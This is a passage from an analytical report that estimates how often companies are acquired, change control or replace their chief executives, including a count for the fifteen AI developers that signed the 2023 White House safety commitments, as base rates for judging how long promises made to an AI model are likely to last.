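Their result supports treating most exits as changes of owner, since other listed companies bought about two-thirds of the listed companies acquired between 1980 and 2020. These companies remain "under public ownership" in the adjusted count, although they have new owners. The result is weaker evidence that the acquired businesses carried on, because the count includes each one until its owner sells it or leaves the exchange, even if the buyer shut it down within a month.

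### How the rate varies with size

Large companies fail less often than small ones but, up to a point, are bought more often. Doidge and colleagues used more than 175,000 yearly observations of companies to estimate how a company's characteristics affect its chance of each kind of delisting. They allowed for profitability, growth, industry and how recently the company had listed. Companies in the smallest of five size groups had about 30% lower odds of leaving through a merger, relative to staying listed, than companies in the largest group. Their odds of being removed for cause were about ten times as high.

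This pattern probably doesn't extend to the very largest companies. The top size group contained hundreds of companies, most of which a bigger rival could afford. Eckbo and Lithell's totals imply that buyers paid an average of about $1.7 billion, in 2020 dollars, for each listed company they acquired between 1980 and 2020. Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading was roughly a thousand times that. Few buyers could raise that much, and competition authorities would examine any that tried.

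The rate appears to fall again among the very largest companies. Buyers acquired 39 of the hundred giants of 1912 over 83 years, which implies a rate of about 0.6% a year. However, the comparison spans different countries and periods, and many of those companies had already shrunk before they were acquired. For a company among the world's largest, 0.6% is best treated as a low estimate, and 4.6% as a high one that becomes more relevant if the company's value collapses.

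### Merger waves

Acquisitions come in waves. In Doidge and colleagues' series, the share of US listed companies acquired each year ranged from under 2% to almost 9%.

| Year | Share acquired |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.87% |
| 1988 | 5.92% |
| 1991 | 2.02% |
| 2000 | 8.56% |
| 2002 | 4.11% |
| 2007 | 7.27% |
| 2009 | 2.86% |
| 2012 | 4.73% |

This is compatible with Daepp and colleagues' finding that the rate does not vary with a company's age, because each age group includes companies from many calendar years.

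Assuming a constant rate causes the largest errors for short promises. Buyers acquired about 7% of listed companies from 1991 to 1993 and about 22% from 1998 to 2000. At the long-run average of 4.64% a year, the share would have been 13% in each three-year period.

Multiplying together a company's chances of avoiding a takeover in each year gives its chance of going a decade without one, assuming companies leave the stock market only through takeovers. That chance was 69% for a company listed at the start of 1975 and 53% for one listed at the start of 1998. The constant-rate estimate of 62% is too low for the first company and too high for the second.

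Takeover waves largely average out over thirty years. The chance of avoiding a takeover is between 22% and 25% in every thirty-year stretch of the record, close to the constant-rate estimate of 24%. However, these stretches share most of their years, so they are not independent tests. More frequent mergers or stricter competition law could also change the average in the future.

Doidge and colleagues found that delistings tend to rise about a year after many new companies list, and to fall after the stock market has done well. For example, new listings peaked at 987 in 1996, and delistings peaked at 919 two years later. This is some reason to use an above-average rate of ownership change for the first few years after a listing boom. But their statistical model covers all delistings, so it does not forecast takeovers specifically.

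### Changes of control that leave the name in place

A company can change owners without changing its name, staff or legal form. Four common events can cause this, and each appears differently in the records.

| Event | What happens | How the records treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a controlling stake | A buyer acquires enough votes to direct the company, and the other shares go on trading | No exit |
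| Return to private ownership | Investors, sometimes including the managers, buy out the public shareholders | An exit, often under "merger" |
| Initial public offering | The company sells shares to the public for the first time | An entry |
| Recapitalisation | The company replaces some of its debt or shares with other securities, which may carry different votes | No exit, unless the shares leave the exchange |

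Sales of controlling stakes are the most serious omission. If an investor buys 51% of the votes, the shares keep trading and the company keeps reporting revenue, so the sale doesn't appear as an exit in either database. Doidge and colleagues' comparison with other countries also leaves out these deals, because it covers only buyers who ended up with all the shares. An AI model relying on the original owners could therefore lose them while every record still showed the company as a survivor.

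Returns to private ownership appear in the data under several labels. Daepp and colleagues' table lists privatisations and leveraged buyouts separately, and together they make up only 3.2% of exits. The stock-exchange data count many such deals as mergers, because investors often set up a new private company to make the purchase. After 1996, private buyers with no business operations of their own made 12.9% of acquisitions. Applying that share to the merger rate of 5.64% gives about 0.7% a year, and adding voluntary delistings brings the rate of return to private ownership to roughly 1.1% a year. Most of these deals are already in the merger rate, so adding the full 1.1% to it would count them twice.

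These databases begin tracking a company at its initial public offering, so they omit any earlier change of owner. The offering can also transfer control, though Anthropic's did not.

A company can also leave the stock market and come back. Eckbo and Lithell count a company that returns after a buyout as a new listing. If investors took a company private and sold it back to the public five years later, its departure would not count as an exit under Daepp and colleagues' method, even though control might have changed twice.

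Recapitalisations are hard to count because most leave control unchanged but some transfer it. When a company can't repay its debts, its lenders may agree to take shares instead and become the new owners, while customers see the same brand and products. Issuing new shares with extra votes can also shift control.

The merger rate therefore misses some changes of control. It also includes a few deals in which control hardly changed, such as a buyout led by an investor who already dominated the company. It probably misses more changes than it wrongly includes, but these records don't show how many more. Adding one percentage point a year to the merger rate to allow for this would lower the chance of keeping the same owners for thirty years from 24% to 18%, ignoring the chance that the company fails.

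### Why a low bankruptcy rate is not enough

If 0.5% of companies failed each year and none were acquired, 87% would still be independent after thirty years. Including acquisitions at 4.64% a year reduces that to 21%.

Doidge and colleagues' average rates show where a group of listed companies would end up if those rates stayed constant.

| Outcome | After ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
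| Still listed | 42% | 8% |
| A buyer has acquired the company | 33% | 52% |
| The company has left for cause or by choice | 25% | 40% |

Some companies in the last row carry on under the same owners, so that row doesn't measure failure. To estimate the probability of independent survival, an analyst would have to add these companies to the first row, but the delisting records lack the information needed to do so.

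The causes of exit can also affect one another. A company close to failure may sell itself to a buyer, so its exit is recorded as a merger and the bankruptcy rate understates the risk of failure. Doidge and colleagues tested for this by predicting the type of each delisting from the company's share price, recent returns, profits and size. Their sample had 4,786 mergers from 1997 to 2012, and their model predicted 4,609. They conclude that only 177 of the mergers involved companies otherwise headed for removal from the exchange. But 177 is the difference between two totals, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and the number of rescues could be higher.

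Making a company financially safer therefore does less to keep it independent than it might seem, because a company that avoids failure can still be bought. If no company ever left for cause or by choice, the share acquired within thirty years would rise from 52% to 76%.

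## Estimating how often the chief executive changes

A company can keep its name and owners and still lose the person who made a promise. At large US companies, 11% to 17% of chief executives leave in an average year, depending on which departures an analyst counts. Such companies fail or change hands much less often.

### The yearly rate

Kaplan and Minton (2012), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, counted chief executive departures at large US companies from 1992 to 2007. They included internal turnover, in which the company carries on and its board appoints someone new, and external turnover, in which the chief executive loses the job because the company is acquired or leaves the stock market in financial distress. Together, these came to 15.8% a year over the whole period and 16.8% a year from 2000.

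If 15.8% of chief executives leave each year, about half are gone after four years. The chance that the same person is still in post is about 18% after ten years (0.842^10) and about 0.6% after thirty (0.842^30). The rate from 2000 gives 16% after ten years and 0.4% after thirty.

Coates and Kraakman (2010), in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, studied S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 2004. Combining the groups they report gives an internal rate of 11.0% a year and a further 2.9% a year through takeovers. They left out companies that were delisted in distress, and including them would bring the total of 13.9% closer to Kaplan and Minton's. At 11.0% a year, 31% of chief executives would remain after ten years and 3% after thirty if their companies faced no takeovers or failures. The internal rate is the better choice for an analyst who already has a separate rate for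 takeovers, since the total would count them twice.

Chief executive turnover varies too much for any single year to give a reliable base rate. In Coates and Kraakman's data, total turnover was 8.6% in 1993, 22.1% in 2001 and 12% in 2003. At the 1993 rate, 41% of chief executives would last ten years, compared with 8% at the 2001 rate. Takeovers caused much of the variation. They accounted for about a seventh of departures in 1993 and between a quarter and a third at the peak of the merger wave.

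### Departures that follow poor results

Kaplan and Minton found that poor share returns predict internal turnover but not external turnover, and that the link grew stronger from the late 1990s. A chief executive can also lose the job because of an industry-wide slump.

It is harder to establish how many chief executives leave because of poor results, since companies need not give the true reason for a departure. Researchers have usually classified departures as forced or voluntary using press reports, the length of notice and the person's age. The best-known method treats most departures at age 60 or above as voluntary. A 62-year-old whom the board quietly pushes into retirement after two bad years is therefore counted as leaving voluntarily.

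Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid this sorting by calling a departure performance-induced if it would not have happened had the company done well, whoever made the decision. They class every other departure as "other", including ordinary retirements and dismissals over personal scandals. They counted 2,727 departures over 23,399 years of service at large, medium-sized and small US listed companies between 1993 and 2011, an overall rate of 11.7% a year.

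Their simpler method has four steps:

1. Rank the companies by share returns relative to their industry over about three years, adjusted for how much the returns usually fluctuate.
2. Take the departure rate in the best-performing tenth, which is 7.7% a year, and assume that these people would have left anyway.
3. Compare it with the rate at each lower level of performance. In the worst tenth it is 18.7%.
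4. Attribute the excess to performance, using the formula below.

performance-induced rate = (total rate − other rate) / (1 − other rate)

For the worst tenth of companies, this gives a performance-induced rate of (0.187 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year. Dividing by (1 − 0.077) accounts for chief executives who would have left in the same year for either reason. The performance-induced rate averages 4.4% a year across all companies, which is 38% of departures.

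This estimate is probably low, because some chief executives who left companies in the best-performing tenth might have stayed if results had been better still. The other method allows for this by modelling two separate risks, one that is constant across levels of performance and one that falls smoothly towards zero as performance improves. It gives an average performance-induced departure rate of 6.4% a year, or 55% of all departures. Both methods miss part of the effect, because share prices tend to rise when investors expect a weak leader to go.

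The traditional way of classifying departures finds far fewer dismissals. When Jenter and Lewellen applied it to their own data, it classified 24% of departures as forced. But the departures it classified as voluntary were twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best, 13.7% a year against 6.8%, which is hard to explain if they had nothing to do with results. Newer counts of forced departures also depend on a judgement about each case. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* scores each departure on how likely it is that the company pushed the person out, and classifies about a third of those from 2017 to 2025 as forced. The yearly share almost doubled between 2017 and 2018, from 18.7% to 36.8%.

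The reason chief executives leave matters for a promise because it helps predict when they will leave. A chief executive would have a 45% chance of lasting a decade if the company stayed in the best-performing tenth throughout, and a 13% chance if it stayed in the worst tenth. No company stays at either extreme for ten years, so these figures are outer limits, but they show that a new leader is most likely to arrive when money is short and an old promise is easiest to drop.

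A long record of success does little to protect a chief executive's job. Jenter and Lewellen found that results from three years ago affect departures about a third as much as last year's results do, and that older results have almost no effect. The rate of performance-induced departures is 7.0% in a chief executive's second year and still 5.3% after seventeen years.

Coates and Kraakman concluded instead that most internal turnover after the first five years is unrelated to performance. The disagreement may arise partly because they studied only S&P 500 companies. Jenter and Lewellen found that larger companies have fewer performance-induced departures and more departures unrelated to performance. Jenter and Lewellen also studied about three times as many departures, so their result is the better starting point for listed companies in general. For a very large company, the link to performance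 may be weaker.

### The counts for 2025 and 2026

The recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates counts chief executives who leave or join companies in 13 stock indices around the world. Its *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports 234 departures for 2025, the most in eight years of counting. The S&P 500 had 59 of them, which implies a rate of about 11.8% a year, and the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies listed in London, had 14.

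Russell Reynolds Associates' annual report, *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, presents 2025 as evidence that high turnover has become normal. It attributes much of the pressure on chief executives to activist investors, who buy shares to force changes at a company. It cites the bank Barclays, which counted 32 chief executives who resigned within a year of an activist campaign. In the S&P 500, however, departures rose only from 58 to 59.

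Six months later, however, turnover had fallen. *Global CEO Turnover Index*, an update by O'Kelley and Combe from the same firm, reports 101 departures in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half figure in nine years. Departures fell from 30 to 19 in Japan's Nikkei 225 and from 36 to 30 in the S&P 500. Those two declines account for the whole global fall of 17, so the total for the other 11 indices did not change.

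Doubling the 30 departures from the first half of 2026 would give only a rough estimate of the year's turnover, 12%. In 2025, 36 of the 59 departures from S&P 500 companies came in the first half, so doubling would have predicted 72. If 2026 follows the same pattern, it will end with about 49 departures, a rate of roughly 10%.

These recent rates look much lower than Kaplan and Minton's, but most of the gap probably comes from what each source counts.

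| Source | Companies and period | Departures counted | Yearly rate | Same person after ten years | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Minton | Large US companies, 1992–2007 | Internal, takeover and distress | 15.8% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Coates and Kraakman | S&P 500, 1992–2004 | Internal only | 11.0% | 31% | 3.0% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | Large, medium and small US listed companies, 1993–2011 | Any change in the named chief executive | 11.7% | 29% | 2.4% |
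| Russell Reynolds Associates | S&P 500, 2025 | Departures from the post | 11.8% | 28% | 2.3% |

Jenter and Lewellen record a departure when a company names a different chief executive, so a company that is bought and absorbed normally adds nothing to their count. The 2025 figure is so close to theirs that it is safest to assume it also excludes takeovers, and to allow for those separately. On that assumption, S&P 500 chief executives now leave about as often as they did twenty years ago.

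Estimates for other groups of companies can be higher. The management magazine strategy+business reported chief executive turnover of about 15% in 2012, with little difference between the world's mature economies. A gap of three percentage points between two single years is not evidence of a trend, since total turnover in the S&P 500 more than doubled between 1993 and 2001.

### Reading tenure figures correctly

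News reports often give the average tenure of chief executives instead of a yearly rate of turnover. Converting one into the other is easy to get wrong because "tenure" can mean two things. Completed tenure is the time from appointment to departure. The tenure of sitting chief executives is the time they have served so far, which makes it a censored lifespan.

Suppose a company has three chief executives in twenty years, one serving sixteen years and the others two years each. The average completed tenure is 6.7 years. Someone who visits on a random day has an 80% chance of meeting the sixteen-year chief executive, but will usually arrive partway through that tenure. The average time served so far, over all possible visits, is 6.6 years. A survey of sitting chief executives therefore overrepresents long tenures but counts only the part of each tenure already served. These two effects almost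 cancel in this example, and they cancel exactly in a stable group with a constant departure rate.

In practice, the average time that sitting chief executives have served often differs from the average completed tenure. Coates and Kraakman call chief executives "managers" if they own less than 1% of their company's shares and "owners" if they own more. Sitting managers had served 5.5 years on average, while those about to leave had served 7.3. If we mistake 5.5 years for the average completed tenure and divide one by it, we get a turnover rate of 18% a year and a 13% chance that a manager lasts ten years. The actual rate for managers, including takeovers, was 14.6% a year, which gives a 21% chance.

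Averages also overstate the typical tenure when a few people serve for decades. Owners made up only 14% of the chief executives who left, but they served 15.5 years on average, which raised the overall mean to 8.5 years. Managers alone had a mean of 7.3 years and a median of 6. The mean can exceed the median even without founders. At Kaplan and Minton's rate of 15.8% a year, the mean tenure is about six years, but half of the group has left after four. An average tenure of six years therefore doesn't mean that a chief executive who makes a promise to a model will probably still be there in year five.

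A few long-serving chief executives can distort the average tenure of those who leave, especially when few leave. According to Russell Reynolds Associates, departing FTSE 100 chief executives had served 6.4 years on average in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the figure was 12.5 years, compared with a nine-year average of 7.7. Worldwide, it rose from 6.6 years in the first half of 2025 to 9.0 a year later. O'Kelley and Combe read the longer tenures as a sign of more stable leadership. That may be right, but the average covers only those who left, and it would also rise if several veterans happened to retire in the same six months. The same doubt applies to the firm's claim that boards have become less patient, which rests partly on a fall in the average from 8.3 years in 2021 to 7.1 in 2025. The number of departures is a better measure of the risk of a change than the tenure of those who leave.

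### How the risk changes with time in post and age

The survival figures above assume a constant rate, which is a reasonable approximation for a large mixed group but a poor one for a particular person. Coates and Kraakman followed chief executives under 60 and separated resignations, dismissals and takeovers. In the early years, each removed between 2% and 3.8% of the remaining chief executives a year. In the fifth year, resignations and takeovers each jumped to about 9%, while dismissals fell to about 1%. Takeovers then became rare, but resignations still removed 7% to 10% a year from the eighth year to the twelfth.

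They suggest that contracts explain the pattern. A board that gives a chief executive a three-to-five-year contract will usually wait until the contract is almost over before judging the results, and a chief executive who expects to be judged harshly may resign or sell the company first. This is a conjecture, and they did not test it against actual contracts.

A newly appointed chief executive is more likely to stay long enough to keep a short promise than a constant departure rate implies. If about 9% leave in each of the first three years, 75% will remain by the end of the third, compared with 62% at the average rate for managers. A promise due in six or seven years also depends on the chief executive staying through the fifth year, when the risk of departure is high. For a chief executive who has already served four years, the constant rate understates the chance of leaving in the next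 year.

Age matters more over longer periods. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, departures unrelated to performance are most common at around 64 to 66. The chief executives in Coates and Kraakman's data were 55 on average while in post and 59 when they left. A 55-year-old would be 85 when a thirty-year promise fell due, so the 0.6% chance given by the constant-rate formula is too high for a typical chief executive. It may be too low for a founder who takes charge at 30, though the founder could still be removed by the board, or lose the job after a sale of the company or poor results.

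### Founders and large shareholders

Founders often lose the chief executive job early. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, which implies a departure rate of about 21% a year, higher than that for the heads of large listed companies. Fewer than a quarter led their company to its stock market listing. Most of the founders who left the job did not choose to. According to Wasserman, founders who give investors more shares and board seats can build more valuable companies but become easier to replace.

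Founders who still run a listed company have survived that period, and they leave the job less often afterwards. The closest group with detailed figures is the owners in Coates and Kraakman's study, many of whom are founders, though some are only large shareholders.

| | Managers (under 1% of shares) | Owners (1% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal turnover per year | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Takeovers per year | 3.2% | 1.7% |
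| Dismissals per year, 1993–2001 (part of internal turnover) | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Average completed tenure | 7.3 years | 15.5 years |
| Same person after ten years | 21% | 31% |
| Same person after thirty years | 0.9% | 3.0% |

The last two rows apply the combined rate of internal turnover and takeovers, 14.6% a year for managers and 11.0% for owners.

Owners' advantage looks larger in the tenure figures than in the yearly rates. A yearly rate of 11.0% implies an average tenure of about nine years, far less than the 15.5 years that departing owners had served. As with famous old companies, the data leave out the failures, here the owners who left early or whose companies never grew large enough to join the S&P 500. The yearly rate is the better guide to how much longer an owner already running a large company will stay.

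The figures also don't show that owning shares keeps a chief executive in place. Owners took charge younger, and their companies' sales grew much faster than rivals', so boards had less reason to remove them. Coates and Kraakman accept that either good performance or a protected position could explain why owners are less likely to sell the company or be dismissed.

Jenter and Lewellen's results help to separate these explanations. Founders were less likely than other chief executives to leave in ways the traditional method counts as forced. But they were at least as likely to leave after poor results, and much less likely to leave for other reasons. Founders therefore seem to last because they rarely choose to leave a successful company. A model should not count on the founder staying if the company does badly.

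A founder with most of the votes is more secure than these averages suggest, because holding 1% of the shares would not stop a board from acting. Coates and Kraakman cite earlier research which found that turnover depended less on performance when directors and executives held at least 5% of the shares, and more when an outside investor did. In their own sample, chief executives under 60 were more likely to leave, or to see the company sold, when outsiders held the large blocks of shares. Voting control can reduce the risk of dismissal and of an unwanted takeover, but founders may still leave because of illness, scandal, boredom or age. It also lets a founder drop a promise without anyone else's approval.

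### Directors and other executives

A promise may outlast the chief executive if other people with authority remember it and still support it, and the next chief executive may be one of them. Of the 32 new chief executives in the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, 88% were internal appointments, and four came from the board. The chief executives studied by Coates and Kraakman had spent an average of 14 years at their companies before taking the job. Most successors will therefore have had the chance to learn of an important promise before taking over, although they may have argued against it when it was made.

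Other senior executives are less reliable as a backup because they tend to leave at about the same time as the chief executive. Talukdar, Mollah and Mishra, in *Why does CEO turnover lead to CFO turnover?*, cite research suggesting that finance chiefs go within six to twelve months of the chief executive. Suppose each has a 31% chance of lasting ten years. If their departures were unrelated, the chance that at least one remained would be 52%. If the finance chief always followed the chief executive out, the chance would be only slightly above 31%. Naming more executives from the same management team in a promise may therefore help less than it seems to.

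After a takeover, executives may stay but lose the power to decide. Coates and Kraakman looked up what happened to 28 managers who left the top job after their fifth year, when takeovers peak. Five had taken a lower post at the acquiring company.

Some directors can stay when the chief executive leaves, so a board can preserve a commitment through a change of leader. Its chance of doing so depends on how many directors must support the promise. For illustration, suppose each director on a board of seven, the size of Anthropic's, has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. After ten years there is a 95% chance that at least one of the original seven remains, but only a 20% chance that four or more do. After thirty years, the chance that even one remains is 26%. Someone on the board will probably remember a ten-year promise, but new members will probably hold the majority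 by then and decide whether to keep it. The odds are worse if directors leave together, as they may after a takeover or a fight with an activist investor.

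## Adjusting the rates for technology companies and AI developers

The rates so far come from companies of every kind. Technology companies differ from the rest less than their reputation suggests, and most of the difference is in their first few years. The history of AI developers is too short to produce reliable rates, but it does show where the general rates might be wrong.

### Technology companies in the general records

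The Bureau of Labor Statistics places software publishers in its information sector, along with film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. Of the sector's workplaces that opened in March 2013, 29.1% were still operating ten years later, compared with 34.7% of all private workplaces. Some AI start-ups may instead fall under professional, scientific and technical services, where 30.9% lasted ten years.

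The bureau's yearly counts show that the gap narrows with age.

| Age of workplace | Closures per year, information | Closures per year, all sectors |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 25.1% | 20.4% |
| Years two to five | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Years six to ten | 8.1% | 7.3% |

An analyst should therefore add several percentage points to the closure rate for a software company in its first year, but less than one point for a company that has lasted five years.

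Listed technology companies may disappear at the same rate as other listed companies. Daepp and colleagues found a half-life of about ten years regardless of sector, although they left telecommunications, utilities and transport out of one comparison because those groups were too small. Sectors with similar half-lives can still lose companies for different reasons. Two sectors could each lose 6% of their companies a year, one mostly to acquisitions and the other mostly to bankruptcy.

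When a company lists may matter more than its industry, since companies that listed during the internet boom were less likely to last five years than those that listed before or after it. These groups include companies outside technology, so they are only a rough guide to how long a technology company survives after listing.

### The dot-com start-ups

The internet boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent for a rush of investment into young technology companies. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) used archived web pages and news searches to find out which of 788 internet companies lasted until 2004. The companies were drawn from 1,142 business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to one American venture capital fund, and all 788 had built a website and put something on sale.

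Of these companies, 48% survived, even though the Nasdaq index fell by 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. A Kaplan–Meier estimate puts their five-year survival at 53%, higher than the 44% for information workplaces that opened in 2013. The comparison slightly favors the dot-coms, because a company had to have something on sale before it entered the sample. However, Goldfarb and colleagues lowered the estimate by counting a company as gone if its website was still online but nobody had updated it for years. They also thought their sample might contain too many weak start-ups, which would lower the estimate further.

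They also compared the dot-coms with earlier new industries.

| Industry | Period | Average yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, during the shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tyres | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tyres, during the shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Tyres | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Television sets | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Internet start-ups | 2000–2004 | 14% |

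A 14% yearly exit rate would leave 22% of companies after ten years and 1% after thirty. The thirty-year figure is almost certainly too low, because companies that survive a new industry's early years usually face less risk later. But past low exit rates in a young industry are weak evidence that the rates will stay low. The tyre makers' exit rate had averaged 10% for sixteen years when it tripled in a single year.

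The 48% figure is too high for a promise that depends on ownership. Goldfarb and colleagues counted a company as a survivor if a buyer had acquired it and still offered its service, and 57 of the survivors had been acquired this way. Excluding them lowers the survival rate to 41%.

The 57 companies make up 7% of the sample. That share probably understates how often buyers acquire venture-backed start-ups, because only about a tenth of the companies in the wider sample had venture capital and the record stops in 2004. A venture capital fund normally has to repay its investors within about ten years, so its managers need a successful company to list its shares or find a buyer. When a venture-backed developer makes a promise, therefore, its owners already plan to sell.

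### Fifteen companies that made promises in 2023

A fair test of AI developers needs a list of companies drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them. One such list is the companies that made voluntary AI safety promises to the US government in 2023. Seven did so on 21 July (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*), and eight more joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They promised, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems before release and to protect unreleased model weights.

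The count runs to 1 December 2026 and follows two rules:

- Control changes when a new owner or group of owners gains enough votes to choose most of the directors.
- The chief executive changes when the person in post at signing leaves, unless the same person returns within ninety days. An interim leader and the permanent successor count as one change.

| Company | Chief executive at signing | Chief executive changed | Control changed |
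|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | No | No |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | No | No |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | No | No |
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman | March 2024 | No, but Microsoft hired most of the staff |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No | No |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | No | No |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | No, but out of post for five days | No, but most directors left |
| Adobe | Shantanu Narayen | December 2026 | No |
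| Cohere | Aidan Gomez | No | No, but has agreed a merger |
| IBM | Arvind Krishna | No | No |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | No | No |
| Palantir | Alex Karp | No | No |
| Salesforce | Marc Benioff | No | No |
| Scale AI | Alexandr Wang | June 2025 | No, but Meta bought a non-voting 49% |
| Stability AI | Emad Mostaque | March 2024 | Probably, in 2024 |

As far as public reports show, all fifteen companies still exist. For the chief executives of Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, "no" means only that no change has been reported, so the count of four changes is a minimum. Each missed change would add two percentage points to the yearly rate.

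The seven July signatories contribute 3.4 years each and the eight September signatories 3.2 years each, which makes about 49 company-years.

| Event | Number | Yearly rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ceases to exist | 0 | 0% | up to 6.1% |
| Control changes, going by votes | 1 | 2.0% | 0.1–11.3% |
| Control changes, also counting the deals at Inflection and Scale AI | 3 | 6.1% | 1.3–17.8% |
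| The chief executive changes | 4 | 8.1% | 2.2–20.8% |

The upper limit in the first row comes from the exponential formula. At a hazard rate h, the chance of no closures in 49 company-years is exp(−49h). That chance falls to 5% when h is ln(20) / 49, or about 6.1% a year, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one closure. At 6.1%, only 16% of companies would last thirty years. Three years without a closure are therefore very weak evidence of whether these companies will exist in the 2050s.

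The rate for chief executives depends slightly on how we measure it. If we count only the time the original fifteen chief executives spent in the job, we get 42 company-years and a departure rate of 9.4%. Adobe's change of chief executive took effect on the last day of the count, so a count that ended a day earlier would have found only three departures.

The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges, which assume that events at different companies are unrelated. All fifteen operated during the same investment boom, and a crash could cause several to close or be sold at once. The sample also leaves out most of the small developers with the highest risk, because the government invited companies that were already prominent.

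### What happened at the companies that changed

Nine of the fifteen were listed throughout, and only Adobe changed its chief executive. Shantanu Narayen, who held the post, said early in 2026 that he would step down. *Adobe picks an enterprise data leader to run Photoshop's owner* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anil Chakravarthy, who had run the company's customer experience business, would succeed him on 1 December. Narayen stays on as executive chair, according to Business Standard's *Meet Anil Chakravarthy, Adobe's new CEO succeeding Shantanu Narayen*, so he will still be on the board of the company he led when it signed.

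At the 11.8% departure rate for the S&P 500 in 2025, these nine companies would have lost three or four chief executives. The chance of losing one or none would have been about 14%, so the low count could easily be luck.

The other three changes were at the six companies that were private when they signed, a rate of 15% a year for that group. With so few events, the 95% range is wide, from 3% to 44%. Each time, the founder who had been running the company left.

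Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, lost its founder, Mostaque, about six months after signing. Tweakers' *Oprichter Stable Diffusion-maker Stability AI stopt als directeur* reported that investors had long wanted him to go because of heavy losses. Two executives filled in until Prem Akkaraju took over in June 2024. Stability AI (2026) has since announced raising $232 million under Akkaraju's leadership. Its board now consists of Akkaraju, the film director James Cameron and three investors, with no seat for Mostaque. The company doesn't publish its shareholders' votes, but the new funding and new board make a change of control likely.

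The "no" for Cohere in the control column is the least certain. In September 2026 the Canadian developer signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the combined company would keep Cohere's name. *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* (Marchandon) reported that the merger still needed regulators' approval and that the German retailer Schwarz Group would invest €500 million. That is about 3% of the companies' April valuation of the combination, $20 billion, and far too little to buy control.

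The merger completes a much larger change at Aleph Alpha, which did not sign the 2023 promises. Its co-founder Jonas Andrulis gave up the chief executive job in 2025 and left in 2026, and the company had already stopped developing frontier models. The developer of a model that Aleph Alpha trained in 2022 would soon have new owners, new leaders and a different business.

Whether control of Anthropic has changed is also a matter of judgement, because the power to elect most of its directors has passed over time to its trust. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so the trust is not an owner under the first rule, and the table shows no change of control.

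People other than the chief executive sometimes make a company's promises. A photograph in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) shows six company leaders waiting for President Biden to speak at the White House in July 2023. By early 2025, three of them had left the jobs they held that day: Suleyman, Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services and Nick Clegg of Meta. The count of chief executives includes only Suleyman's departure.

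### Deals that move the people and leave the company

Some large technology companies get most of what a takeover would give them without buying control. They hire a start-up's founder and leading staff, and pay the start-up for a licence or a minority stake. The start-up continues to exist as a legal entity with the same shareholders.

Inflection was an early example. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its co-founders, including Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

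Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. Wang, the founder, became Meta's chief AI officer but remained chairman of Scale AI. After an interim leader had run the company for more than a year, Scale AI named Francis deSouza as permanent chief executive from August 2026 (Scale AI, 2026). Dina's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026) describes the appointment as a turn towards business customers. The finance chief is leaving too, which fits the wider tendency of finance chiefs to leave soon after chief executives. Estrada's *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (2026) reported the successor's appointment in December.

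Neither deal changed who controlled the votes, so the main count excludes both. It uses votes because they decide who can appoint the directors. But a promise can also depend on the people who understood it and the money set aside for it. After such a deal, the start-up is still bound by its promise, but the people who made it work for a company that isn't. A model should therefore use the higher rate of 6.1% a year if it is relying on the original organisation to remain intact, and the lower rate of 2.0% if it is relying only on the original shareholders to keep control.

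### Five days at OpenAI

The result can depend heavily on the counting rule, as OpenAI's case shows. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend, followed by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman.

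The ninety-day rule excludes this episode because the same person was in charge before and after it. Counting it would raise the number of changes from four to five and the yearly rate from 8.1% to 10.1%. Excluding it makes sense for a payment due in ten years, since five days would hardly matter, but not for a promise that an interim leader could irreversibly break, such as a promise not to delete a model's weights.

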